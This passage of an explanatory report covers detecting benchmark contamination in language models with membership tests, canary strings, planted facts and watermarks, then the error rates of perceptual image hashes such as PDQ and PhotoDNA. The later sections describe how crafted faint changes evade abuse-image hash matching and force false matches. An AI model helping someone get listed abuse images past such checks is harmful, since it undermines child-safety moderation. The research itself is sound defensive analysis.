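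If the training data contain paraphrases, there is even less reason to expect a model to score higher on the published wording. Opoku and Banahene trained two small models on rewritten questions and found no such advantage. In Xiao and Cheng's reanalysis, models trained on a paraphrased test scored about 9 points lower on the originals than on the paraphrases, after correction for the gap in a clean model. A paraphrase audit could therefore make such a model look unusually robust.

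When Opoku and Banahene rewrote ARC's multiple-choice questions, they left the answer options unchanged, so a model that had memorised the correct option could still recognise it. Their audit of five open models on GSM8K and ARC found no sign of contamination, but they present this only as evidence about exact wording, not as proof that the models are uncontaminated.

Entirely new questions avoid some of these problems. GSM1k, for example, is a set of new arithmetic problems written to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Opoku and Banahene report that some model families scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while others did about as well as on GSM8K. This comparison can detect gains that survive paraphrasing, but not gains that extend to every problem of the same type. Small differences in difficulty can also create a gap between the two scores.

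### Reasoning models

Membership tests are harder to apply to reasoning models, which write out many steps before they answer. An auditor usually has a benchmark's questions and final answers, but not the worked solutions that the model may have trained on. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore had models answer each question eight times and applied the tests to those responses. They trained models on half the questions from each of six benchmarks and measured how well ten tests distinguished those questions from the rest.

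In their main experiment, the researchers taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason by training it on worked solutions, including some for test questions. Three likelihood tests, including loss and Min-K%, then had an average AUROC of about 73%, and LiRA reached 89%. The researchers next trained the model with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, without adding any test questions. The averages fell to about 58% for the likelihood tests and 80% for LiRA.

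Some of the inflation in the model's scores remained after reinforcement learning. Before this stage, the contaminated model scored an average of 8.8 points higher than a clean model. Afterwards, it scored an average of 5.0 points higher than a clean model given the same reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues report 7.1 points, but they compare the contaminated model with a clean one that had not had reinforcement learning.

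The detection tests did worse when contamination came at the end of training. Wang and colleagues trained four reasoning models on worked solutions to benchmark questions, which raised average scores by 3 to 12 points, depending on the model. Most detection tests performed close to chance, and LiRA's average AUROC ranged from 52% to 66%. Results for single benchmarks are much less certain. Each year's AIME exam, for instance, has 30 questions, so the comparison is between 15 seen and 15 unseen ones. With so few questions, a detection test that performs at chance would get an AUROC below 40% or above 60% about a third of the time.

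The probabilities help explain why the tests failed. Membership tests need a difference between seen and unseen items, but the contaminated training raised the models' confidence on both halves of the questions by a similar amount. Spiesberger and colleagues found that accuracy also rose on unseen questions. A test can therefore have an AUROC of 50% even when contamination has raised the score on the whole benchmark.

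A model can also train on test questions during reinforcement learning, where it practises on its own attempts and need not see a reference solution. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) compares this with ordinary fine-tuning on a set of mathematics problems. Two passes of fine-tuning on problems with solutions raised the loss test's AUROC from 49% to 91%. After reinforcement learning, accuracy was 17.0% on the practised problems and 8.8% on the others, but losses on the two groups had changed by almost the same amount. The accuracy gap is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 15.9 points. Wang and colleagues found that practising on test questions during a short period of reinforcement learning did not clearly inflate scores, so the size of this risk probably depends on how long the training lasts.

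A model's internal representations may show signs of contamination even when its likelihoods do not. *LaRA* (2026) describes an attempt to detect contamination from reinforcement learning by comparing these representations layer by layer. Outsiders can try this on open-weight models, but not on models available only through an online service.

### When an audit finds nothing

An audit can find nothing because the model is clean or because the test is too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, calculate how much contamination a test could be expected to find. The answer depends on the number of questions, *m*, and on the test's efficacy, *e*, which is the difference between its average scores for seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation for unseen ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting contamination, with a 5% chance of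 a false alarm, the share of the benchmark that the model has seen must be at least about

2.49 / (*e* √*m*)

With an efficacy of 0.5 and 200 questions, an auditor can detect contamination only if it affects at least 35% of the benchmark. With 1,000 questions, the minimum is 16%. If the model saw reworded questions and this halved the efficacy, the auditor would need four times as many questions to detect the same share. In the researchers' experiments with a small model, verbatim copies left a stronger signal than paraphrases.

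The formula is only a rough guide. When Shihab and colleagues used it to choose sample sizes, the results fell short of the planned accuracy in all nine cases where the comparison data had passed their checks. Simulating the actual test worked better. Both methods require examples known to be in the model's training data and comparable examples that are not, which are hard to obtain for a closed model.

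Paraphrase audits can also have low statistical power. Opoku and Banahene's rule declares contamination only if the intervals for both the raw gap and the corrected gap exclude zero. It would flag a real 10-point advantage on the published wording in only 5–11% of audits, so they recommend reporting the whole interval instead of a verdict. For four of the ten model-benchmark pairs they audited, the interval ruled out an advantage of more than about 5 points. For the other six, the upper limit was higher, up to 21 points.

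## Marking a benchmark before release

A publisher who expects a benchmark to leak can mark it before release. By including a canary string, the publisher asks developers to leave the benchmark out of their training data. Planted text and statistical watermarks can leave traces in any model trained on them, and the publisher can test for those traces later. Marking does not help with benchmarks that are already public, because unmarked copies are in circulation.

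### Canary strings

A canary string is a long, unique sequence of characters that a publisher puts in a benchmark's files. A developer who deletes every document containing the string removes the benchmark without knowing its questions. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, an online essay, traces the practice to BIG-bench, a collection of language-model tests from 2022. Many later benchmarks put BIG-bench's string inside their own, so that a filter for the original would catch them too.

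A search for the string is exact and needs no threshold, but it finds only documents that still contain it. Someone who posts a single question on a forum, or paraphrases the whole test, will usually omit the string.

A canary filter also works only if developers run it, and the essay reports that Google does not. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replies that Google removes text containing benchmark questions, with or without a canary string, and considers this the stronger method. Google's method is probably stronger for copied questions that have lost the string, but a canary filter would catch a page that carries the string and discusses a question in other words, so a developer would do best to use both.

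Several models can reproduce the BIG-bench canary string, including GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. This is surprising for Claude Opus 4.5, because Anthropic lists canary strings among the filters it used for that model. Still, a model could have learned the string from a blog post about evaluation or from another benchmark that reused it. Reusing one string made filtering easier but made it harder to tell which test had leaked.

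### Planted text

Text that occurs nowhere else is better evidence of training. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) planted long synthetic sequences in documents and used a model's predictions to identify which ones it had trained on, with an AUROC of 0.75. They had to repeat a sequence up to 1,000 times to achieve this.

Shilov and colleagues designed slightly altered traps to survive deduplication, and these traps tolerate quite large changes. When they replaced 32 of 100 tokens in the altered copies, the AUROC was still 0.68, compared with 0.59 for a single copy. But the publisher made these changes and always left one copy of each trap intact, whereas someone who rewrites the document could alter every copy.

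Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, planted an invented fact instead of a fixed sequence. Their documents describe "Heritage Pie", a dish from Argentina made with pheasant, okra and papaya. To test a model, they compare its loss on the planted fact with its losses on 1,000 control versions that name other countries and ingredients:

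*z* = (loss on the planted fact − average loss on the controls) / standard deviation of the control losses

If the controls have an average loss of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a loss of 2.6 on the planted fact gives a *z* of −2. A model that had never seen the documents would score below −1.7 only about 5% of the time.

Small models trained on 100 million tokens passed that mark once the data contained at least 256 of the documents, less than 0.1% of the total. The team also further trained a 7-billion-parameter model on data with 1,000 such documents, then trained it to answer trivia questions. When asked about the pie, it gave the planted details 76.5% of the time, so this test can work when only a model's answers are available.

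The team also compared exact repeats of one document with paraphrases by a language model and with separately written documents in several styles. More varied wording weakened the mark, but the difference largely disappeared as the number of documents grew. This is encouraging because a faithful paraphrase has to keep the planted detail about the pie in Argentina. However, the publisher produced all the variants, and someone who copies only a benchmark's questions would leave that detail out. A positive result also shows only that the model trained on the planted documents, which may have spread separately from the test.

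### A watermark in the questions

*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to mark the questions themselves. The publisher has a language model reword every question, using a secret key to slightly bias the model's choice of words.

Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. The watermarking software uses the key and the two preceding tokens to split the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half, then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the logits of the green tokens. The split changes with the preceding tokens, so a token that is green in one place can be red in another.

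Suppose the model is rewording the question about the farmer and has written "How many sheep". The next word is equally likely to be "remain" or "are" (as in "are left"), and the key makes "are" green but not "remain". With δ = 2, the odds of "are" rise by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4, so the model generates it 88% of the time. Where only one token makes sense, such as the number 12, the bias rarely changes the output. In one science question that Sander and colleagues reworded, 73% of the tokens were green with δ = 4, compared with 47% without a watermark.

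A model that trains on the reworded questions learns some of these preferences. To measure them, the tester runs the model on the published questions, records the token it ranks most likely at each position, and counts how many of these predictions are green. The test scores each combination of context and prediction only once, because repeats are not independent evidence.

A model that has never seen the questions should predict green tokens about half the time. If *S* of *N* predictions are green, the p-value is the probability of getting at least *S* heads in *N* tosses of a fair coin:

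*p* = P(*X* ≥ *S*), where *X* ~ Binomial(*N*, ½)

With 10,000 predictions, the expected number of green predictions is 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. A count of 5,150 is three standard deviations above that and gives a p-value of about 0.001. In a benchmark a quarter of the size, the same 51.5% share would give a p-value of about 0.07, which is weak evidence.

### Who controls the false alarms

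The p-value is the chance that a clean model would score at least this high. Sander and colleagues also describe it as a limit on the probability that the model is clean, but that probability depends partly on how common contamination is.

The publisher controls this false-alarm rate because the randomness comes from the key. A clean model may have an unusual style, but the words it uses most are as likely to be green as red, since nothing in its training depended on the key. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) proves a similar guarantee for its watermark. For any fixed set of model outputs, at most 5% of the possible keys would give a p-value of 0.05 or less, whatever the model's design or training. The publisher therefore doesn't need the developer's data or a comparable set of unseen questions, which many tests of unmarked benchmarks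 require. The publisher must, however, choose the key at random, keep it secret and set the cut-off in advance.

A random key does not guarantee the stated false-alarm rate if the test makes other assumptions. In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) create several watermarked rewordings of a benchmark, each with its own key, then publish one and keep the others private. If a model predicts the public version consistently better than the private ones, it has probably trained on it. But the public version can also happen to be easier for a clean model to predict. Rastogi and colleagues found no false alarms in 30 checks of clean models, but when Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of keys, the false-alarm rate reached 15.8%, compared with the test's nominal rate of 5%.

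### How much contamination the watermark reveals

Sander and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of web text. They replaced 4, 8 or 16 of the 10,000 training batches with marked questions from ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, two sets of science questions, and from a 5,000-question sample of MMLU. The table shows the accuracy gain in percentage points and the p-value.

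| Contaminated batches | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0; *p* = 0.5 | 0; *p* = 0.5 | 0; *p* = 0.13 |
| 4 | +4.3; *p* = 0.001 | +3.1; *p* = 0.06 | +5.1; *p* = 0.000002 |
| 8 | +9.5; *p* = 0.000003 | +9.9; *p* = 0.00003 | +10.2; *p* < 10⁻¹² |
| 16 | +18.2; *p* < 10⁻¹² | +24.9; *p* < 10⁻¹² | +23.5; *p* < 10⁻¹² |

The test detected a gain of between 4 and 5 points on ARC-Easy but was inconclusive for one of 3 points on ARC-Challenge, which has little more than half as much text. Smaller models needed more contaminated batches to gain as many points, but models of three sizes all had p-values around 0.00001 when they gained about 6 points on MMLU. The p-value therefore tracks score inflation fairly well, at least when the model trains on the marked wording.

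The watermark can damage the questions. Llama models ranked in the same order on the original and marked versions of ARC-Easy, but some questions, especially mathematical ones, stopped making sense. When Huang and colleagues used a small rewording model to apply the same kind of watermark to MMLU, an AI judge found that only 82% of the questions kept their correct answer. A publisher would have to check every question by hand or use a better rewording model.

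Another limitation is that the test needs the model's predictions at every position, so for a closed model the developer would have to run it. STAMP also needs token probabilities, but it can detect very light exposure. Rastogi and colleagues inserted four benchmarks once each into 6.7 billion tokens of training data and got p-values between 0.0007 and 0.000007. *Perturb Your Data* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2025) describes marking text by choosing among several paraphrases, and also reports detecting data that made up less than 0.001% of a training corpus.

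Other watermarks can be detected using only the text that a model writes. In *Leave No TRACE*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found traces of their watermark in the answers of models fine-tuned on marked datasets. In one model, the traces were still unmistakable after further training on 2.94 million unmarked examples. Huang and colleagues instead edit questions so that randomly chosen pairs of words occur together more often. They then have the suspect model write 20,000 questions and check whether it favours those pairs. In their comparison on multiple-choice benchmarks, their method detected training in 58 of 60 runs, and the method from Zhang and colleagues did so in 36.

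Huang and colleagues' watermark is harder to detect when the marked questions are a small part of the fine-tuning data. They could detect it in all four models they tested when the questions made up 3.3% of the tokens, but only in the two larger models at 0.7%. They did not test it in pretraining, where the share would usually be much smaller.

### Paraphrase and translation

Studies of watermarks in AI-written text suggest that rewording weakens the mark. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a single paraphrase by an unrelated model reduced the detection rate to 35% for one generator's text and 57% for another's, with a false-match rate of at most 1.1%. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports better results for three other watermarks. Their AUROC fell from above 0.99 to between 0.87 and 0.90 after one paraphrase, and to between 0.93 and 0.98 after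 translation into French and back.

These figures describe the text, not a model trained on it. Detecting the bias in a model is harder because the model learns only part of it, but a publisher can make detection easier by combining evidence from thousands of questions.

Huang and colleagues tested a trained model directly, though only after light edits. They made three kinds of random changes to marked questions from three benchmarks, then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on the results. The average p-value was still below 0.05 in all nine cases for the word-pair test, in seven for the test from Sander and colleagues, and in five for STAMP. Sander and colleagues' test did worst on ARC-Easy, where its p-value rose from 0.000000005 to 0.059. Huang and colleagues developed the word-pair test themselves and used only one model, but their results show that even edits much lighter than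 a paraphrase can hide strong traces.

Full rewriting is even harder for a watermark to survive. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) reports that rewriting text before training can remove the watermark traces that the trained model would otherwise carry. Sander and colleagues say that their method is mainly for unintentional contamination and that rephrasing would weaken it. Huang and colleagues do not aim for a watermark that survives arbitrary rewriting, which earlier work showed to be impossible for any strong watermark.

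Translating a benchmark before training probably weakens a watermark more than the French results suggest, because that text was translated back into English before the test. A model that trains on a French version learns French word sequences, while the publisher tests for preferences among English ones. An invented fact is more likely to survive, since a translator would normally keep it, but Cui and colleagues tested only English documents.

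A publisher who mainly fears accidental copying should watermark the questions, because verbatim copies keep the watermark, and add a canary string for developers who filter by it. Planted facts are the most promising option against someone who rewords the test, since they are the only mark discussed here that models have learned from fully reworded documents. But no one has yet shown that any mark survives when an independent rewriter paraphrases or translates a whole benchmark before a model trains on it.

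## Matching images against a list of known content

A perceptual hash records only the coarse pattern of light and dark in a picture, so it can still match the picture after resizing or conversion. But different pictures can share that pattern, and a service that makes trillions of comparisons will find some that do.

### From a picture to 64 bits

pHash is one of the simplest perceptual hashes. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes the version they used to remove repeats from a training set for image generators. The software converts a picture to greyscale and shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels. A discrete cosine transform then expresses it as a mixture of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine stripes, with a numerical weight for each. The software keeps the 64 weights for the broadest patterns and writes a 1 for each weight above their median and a 0 for each of the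 others, which produces a 64-bit code.

To compare two pictures, the software counts the bits in which their codes differ, a figure called the Hamming distance. Suppose a photograph of a lighthouse has the code C3A5 19E4 7B06 D2F8, where each character stands for four bits. A smaller, resaved copy has the code C3A5 19E6 7B06 D2F0. The 4 has changed to a 6 (0100 to 0110) and the 8 to a 0 (1000 to 0000), so the distance is 2. A photograph of a bicycle has the code 5A17 8CD3 2E94 61BE, which differs from the lighthouse's in 32 of the 64 bits. With a threshold of 4, the smaller copy matches and the bicycle does not. The threshold is a maximum distance, so raising it makes the check looser.

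If every bit were an independent coin toss, the chance that two unrelated pictures differ in at most *t* bits would be

Σ C(64, *k*) / 2^64, for *k* from 0 to *t*

where C(64, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 64 bits. For a threshold of 4, this gives about 4 in 100 trillion. Doubling the threshold to 8 makes a false match some 7,500 times as likely, although the chance is still only about 3 in 10 billion. Codes of real pictures coincide much more often than this.

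### PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash

The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) groups perceptual hashes by whether they divide a picture into squares, transform it into waves or use a machine-learning model. The best-known systems include one of each type.

PDQ uses waves, like pHash. Facebook offered it to other platforms and non-profits in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), explaining that it had drawn on its experience of detecting abuse across billions of posts. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) describes PDQ as starting from a larger picture, 64 by 64 pixels, and producing 256 bits. PDQ also gives a quality score, which helps identify pictures too uniform to hash reliably. Its developers regard a distance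 of 30 or less as a confident match.

Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009, and the full algorithm is still secret. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, reconstructed a likely version from public information. This version shrinks an image to 26 by 26 grey pixels and divides these into 36 overlapping squares. For each square, it records how strongly the brightness rises and falls in the horizontal and vertical directions, as four values between 0 and 255. The resulting 144 numbers are the image's hash. The usual way to compare two hashes is by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If every value differed by 12.5, for example, the distance would be 150.

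Apple's NeuralHash uses a neural network to convert an image into a 96-bit code. Apple proposed it in 2021 to find known child abuse images among photos users upload to iCloud, but withdrew the plan after criticism of its privacy and security. Other learned methods, such as SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection), produce an embedding instead of a short code. SSCD was trained on heavily altered copies to give an image and its variants similar embeddings.

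### Ordinary edits

In *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2023) measured how much common edits change an image's hash. They took a million photographs from Flickr, edited 250,000 of them in several ways and compared the hash of each edited version with that of its original. The table gives the average share of bits that differed.

| Comparison | pHash | PDQ | NeuralHash |
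|---|---|---|---|
| Original and compressed copy | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Original and resized copy | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Original and cropped copy | 17% | 33% | 6% |
| Original and mirror image | 49% | 50% | 28% |
| Two unrelated photographs | 49% | 50% | 50% |

Compression and resizing barely change an image's hash, partly because these methods shrink every image before hashing it. Cropping changes the hash much more because it moves the remaining content to new positions. For PDQ, cropping changes an average of 33% of the bits, or about 83, far more than the 30 its developers allow for a confident match. NeuralHash is much more robust to cropping, but not to mirroring.

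A service can deal with mirroring by also hashing a flipped version of each upload. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested a form of PDQ that compares all eight ways of flipping and turning a picture. This takes little extra computation, but it gives each upload eight chances of a false match instead of one. Cropping has no equally simple remedy, because a service cannot know which part of a picture someone will keep.

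McKeown and Buchanan could not test PhotoDNA because Microsoft restricts access to it. Steinebach tested it on 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses, which are harder to tell apart than random pictures. With a threshold of 150, it matched about 99% of the compressed and resized copies and never matched two different photographs. Cropping again caused many more misses, and Steinebach concludes that a threshold high enough to compensate for cropping would inevitably produce a substantial number of false matches. The tested version had no protection against mirroring or rotation, but Microsoft announced an update to address both in 2023.

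These are edits that people make for ordinary reasons, so the results say little about someone who alters a picture to avoid a match.

### Unrelated pictures with similar codes

Aubin and colleagues used a perceptual hash, pHash, to remove duplicates from MONET, a large and varied image collection. They removed about 19.7 million images that repeated others from the same source and another 1.94 million that repeated images from a different source. The finished set has 103.8 million images.

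Even at a distance of one bit, some of the matching images were unrelated. One group showed small objects against plain backgrounds, including a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug. Another contained a shoe, a memory card and a pill, each centred on white. The software discards colour and fine detail, which leaves little of each image except a small dark shape in the middle of a pale square.

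Copies were up to 4 bits apart in the team's published examples, and cropped or flipped copies were much further apart. These distances overlap with those between unrelated pictures, so no threshold can separate the two groups.

Unrelated photographs can share a code even when a hash separates them well on average. In McKeown and Buchanan's tests of Wavehash, two unrelated photographs differed in 49% of bits on average, close to the ideal of 50%, yet 5,527 of the million photographs had exactly the same code. Adding the same plain border to unrelated photographs also made their codes more similar, reducing the average difference between their pHash codes from 49% to 43%.

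Calculated false-match rates deserve caution for the same reason. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) presents DinoHash, a learned hash, as considerably more robust than NeuralHash. DinoHash's false-match rates were too small to measure, so the paper calculates them with a formula. The pHash formula above would also have predicted practically no one-bit matches between a shoe and a memory card.

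### One in 50 billion

A 2023 report by the European Commission puts PhotoDNA's false-match rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion, "based on testing". In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (USENIX Security 2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel trace this number to a 2019 report by Farid that does not explain how the estimate was made. They also point out that Microsoft, Farid and the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children had set the same number as a design requirement in 2008, 11 years before Farid's report.

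Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured false-match rates by hashing 202,599 celebrity portraits and the same number of pictures without people. They looked for matches within each set and judged whether the matching pictures really were alike. The pictures without people produced no false matches with either PhotoDNA or NeuralHash. The portraits gave the following results.

| System | Threshold | False matches | Missed matches |
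|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 150 | 1 | 24.1% |
| PhotoDNA | 175 | 32 | 17.8% |
| NeuralHash | identical codes only | 12 | 64.7% |

Portraits are hard to tell apart because they have similar layouts. For pictures without people, each bit of a NeuralHash code was about as likely to be 1 as 0. For portraits, 30 of the 96 bits had the same value more than 65% of the time, so they carried less information. An ideal 96-bit code should produce its first false match after about 280 trillion pictures, but NeuralHash produced one after about 70,000. On portraits, it was no better than an ideal 31-bit code. Heavy blurring made the faces even more alike and raised the number of false matches from 12 to 270.

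The missed-match rates are much higher than the roughly 1% Steinebach found for PhotoDNA, but the studies defined a match differently. Steinebach used compressed and resized copies of a single photograph. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also counted pictures with different filters and separate photographs in nearly the same pose as matches, though a service may not need to detect these. NeuralHash would also have missed fewer copies if the test had accepted similar codes as well as identical ones, as Apple's design did.

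Comparing a false-match rate with the figure of 1 in 50 billion requires knowing what each rate measures. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report the share of pictures that falsely match at least one other picture in the collection, which rises as the collection grows. For PhotoDNA with a threshold of 150, they estimate this share at 0.005% in a collection of a million portraits and 0.51% in one of 100 million. Raising the threshold to 175 increases the estimate for 100 million portraits to 16.1%.

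A false-match rate per comparison does not depend on the size of the collection. After the removal of known duplicates, the portraits form about 19.6 billion pairs, so the one false match at the stricter threshold is a rate of roughly 1 in 20 billion. With a threshold of 175, the rate is about 1 in 600 million. The first rate is fairly close to the official figure of 1 in 50 billion, and a rate based on a single event could easily be several times too high or too low, so the measurements do not rule out the official figure as a rate per comparison at the stricter threshold. But the 2008 requirement refers to the chance of misclassifying an image, and a service compares each image with its entire list.

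### What this means for a large service

Consider a service with 10 million uploads a day and a list of 300,000 images, the size that Steinebach cites for the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that compiles such a list. The expected number of false matches is

uploads × images on the list × false-match rate per comparison

The service makes 3 trillion comparisons a day, so even a tiny rate adds up.

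| Assumed false-match rate | Expected false matches |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50 billion uploads | one in about 14 years |
| 1 in 50 billion comparisons | 60 a day |
| PhotoDNA on portraits, threshold 150 | about 150 a day |
| PhotoDNA on portraits, threshold 175 | about 4,900 a day |

The last two rows are probably too high for a real service, because they treat every upload and every listed image as a portrait. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge that their collection of mostly frontal celebrity faces is narrow and that real abuse material may produce fewer errors. They asked organisations with access to such material for an independent test but had received no positive response when they submitted the paper. Even if real material does produce fewer errors, the service would need an error rate about 150 times lower than the one at the stricter threshold to have only one false match a day.

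By the same figures, loosening the threshold to catch more copies also produces many more false matches. Suppose 1,000 of the day's uploads are real copies of listed images and the study's missed-match rates apply. With a threshold of 150, the service finds 759 copies and 150 false matches, so about five in six flags are correct. With a threshold of 175, it finds 822 copies and 4,900 false matches, so only about one flag in seven is correct. The looser threshold adds about 75 false matches for each additional copy it finds.

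Catching more heavily altered variants would require a still higher threshold. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ended their analysis at 225 because the number of false matches rose dramatically beyond that point. A service that raises its threshold to catch easily made variants will therefore soon flag mostly unrelated pictures, and it may still miss the most heavily altered variants.

Learned methods improve this trade-off but do not remove it. Kazempourradi and colleagues compared 21 image-matching methods on product photographs with 35 kinds of alteration, some of them severe. They set each method's threshold so that it would falsely match 1 in 10 million pairs. The best method, a network trained specifically to detect copies, recognised 75.5% of the altered images. DINOv2, a general-purpose network, recognised 65.0% and was the best method that a company could freely use.

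An error rate of 1 in 10 million pairs is low enough for the benchmark's list of 98,985 images, where it produces about one false match per 100 unlisted pictures. At the imaginary service, the same rate would produce 300,000 false matches a day. Most of the benchmark's false matches came from near-copies in the product catalogue, so a list of more varied pictures might produce fewer. But the test could not measure rates below 1 in 100 million, and even that rate would produce 30,000 false matches a day at the service. The test therefore does not show how many altered copies these networks would catch at the error rates a large platform needs.

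### A second check

A service can use a loose threshold to find candidates and then apply a second test to them. If the second test accepted 95% of the real copies but only 1% of the false matches, a service with the PhotoDNA threshold at 175 would end up with 781 copies and 49 false matches a day. That is more copies and fewer false matches than it would get from the stricter threshold alone.

Requiring two tests to agree helps only if they make different mistakes. Aubin and colleagues ran SSCD after pHash and removed another 5.22 million images, many of them crops, flips and recoloured versions that pHash had missed. They used SSCD to find more duplicates, not to confirm the first matches, but their examples include cases where a combined rule would have mattered. SSCD gave two bar charts with the same design but unrelated data a cosine similarity of 0.92, well above the threshold of 0.75.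 The charts' pHash codes were 20 bits apart, so a rule that required both methods to agree would have kept both charts. Two images with the same portrait but different quotations had a similarity of 0.91 and codes only 4 bits apart, so the combined rule might still have deleted one.

Kazempourradi and colleagues tested a more elaborate second step, which finds matching details in two pictures and checks whether they line up geometrically. At a fixed rate of false matches, this step did not increase the number of altered copies found. This may be partly because near-copies in a product catalogue share many details as well as a layout.

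Apple planned to flag an account only after about 30 matching images, according to its engineers. At the rate measured for identical NeuralHash codes, a person with 10,000 portraits would have about two false matches against a list of 300,000 images. The chance of reaching 30 would be negligible if such errors were independent, but they may not be, because someone who takes many similar photographs could get many similar errors. A threshold like this also cannot help a person who wants to keep one particular intimate photograph off a platform, since a single upload would never reach it.

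The remaining option is human review, which Young and colleagues recommend for possible matches. If a reviewer needs one minute per flag, the 909 flags at the stricter threshold take about 15 hours a day, which is work for two people. The roughly 5,700 flags at the looser threshold take 95 hours and require twelve people, to find 63 more copies. Reviewers also have to look at private pictures that should never have been flagged. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite a false-match rate of 0.12% after appeals, which Meta reported for 2024. They consider this consistent with their own estimates, but the two are hard to compare because a rate after appeals probably describes the content that Meta acted on, not all uploads.

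Reviewers can check matches more reliably if they can see the original next to the upload. Young and colleagues note that keeping even a small version of each picture takes much more storage than keeping only its hash. Storing a copy would also defeat the purpose of a service such as StopNCII, where the original is supposed to stay on its owner's device. Without the original, a reviewer has only the upload and the matching hash.

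## Matching images that have been altered or regenerated

The error rates in the previous section come from copies that nobody had altered to avoid a match. Someone who wants to get a listed picture past a hash can calculate a faint change that moves the picture's hash away from the one on the list but leaves the picture looking much the same. They can also have a generative model edit or redraw the picture, for example with a new background or in another style. This second method requires no knowledge of the hash, because a large enough change to the visible layout prevents a match.

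Most research on evading perceptual hashes concerns faint changes to an image, and so do the defences against evasion. A hash that withstands faint changes may still fail to recognise a redrawn picture. The evidence on redrawn pictures comes from separate studies of copy detection, AI image editors and watermarks.

### Faint changes aimed at a hash

Published success rates for evading detection with faint changes range from 1% to almost 100%. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021) reported that more than 99.9% of altered images escaped detection by common hashes, including pHash and PDQ. The attackers did not know how the hash worked but could compute the hashes of as many images as they liked. Such access is realistic if the hash runs on the user's phone, as Apple planned for NeuralHash, but less so if a platform computes it on its servers.

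Jain and colleagues also considered two simple remedies. Adding altered copies to the list would not help much, because the alterations are too varied to predict. A threshold loose enough to make evasion harder would probably flag more than a billion images a day on messaging services.

Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) argued in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* that earlier studies had given attackers too much freedom. They tested 100 photographs, limiting both the distortion of each picture and the number of attempts. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed at least 30% of the bits in the hash. The most effective attack on each hash succeeded on 1% of the photographs for PDQ, 28% for NeuralHash and 92% for PhotoDNA. They concluded that all three hashes are notably robust, but their result for PhotoDNA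 contradicts this.

Much of the disagreement about PDQ comes from the number of attempts each study allowed. Attacks in an earlier study with a similar limit on distortion evaded PDQ 73% of the time, but that study allowed millions of attempts per picture, while Madden and colleagues allowed thousands.

The study's definition of a successful attack also makes PDQ look safer than it would be in use. An attack must change 30% of the hash's 256 bits, or 77 bits, which is far above the 30-bit threshold for a confident match. A platform using that threshold would miss an altered copy that differs in 50 bits, but the same copy would count as a failed attack in the study.

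Attackers who know the design of a hash are much better at defeating it. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) evaded PhotoDNA in almost every test with pictures that looked the same as the originals, and they could also make harmless pictures match listed ones. They judge PhotoDNA unreliable for detecting illegal content. They published a mathematical description of a function that gave the same results as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images, so operators can no longer rely on the algorithm being secret.

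When Kazempourradi and colleagues gave attackers full knowledge of PDQ, the success rate still depended on how much the attackers could distort the image, rising from 22% to 56% and then to 97% as the limit increased. The main learned hashing methods in the benchmark failed every time, even at the faintest level of distortion. But changes calculated against other networks never evaded PDQ, so an attacker needs to know which hash a platform uses.

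The studies therefore disagree much more about what attackers can do than about how the hashes behave. Casual users may lack the knowledge and patience for these attacks. But PDQ's code is public, and so now is a description of PhotoDNA, so an operator should expect some attackers to know the design.

Choosing a hash that tolerates more alteration can make it easier for attackers to cause false matches. In the same benchmark, informed attackers made unrelated pictures match a chosen listed image in 87% of tests against the best copy-detection network, but in only 6% against PDQ, even when they could change the pictures much more.

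### Training a hash to resist

Madden and colleagues propose flipping a random tenth of the bits in each hash so that attackers get unreliable feedback. This defence cut the highest attack success rate against PhotoDNA from 92% to 27%. For PDQ, though, a confident match allows at most 30 bits to differ, and the flips would use up about 26 of them, leaving little room for ordinary edits. The defence also does nothing against attackers who can run the original hash themselves.

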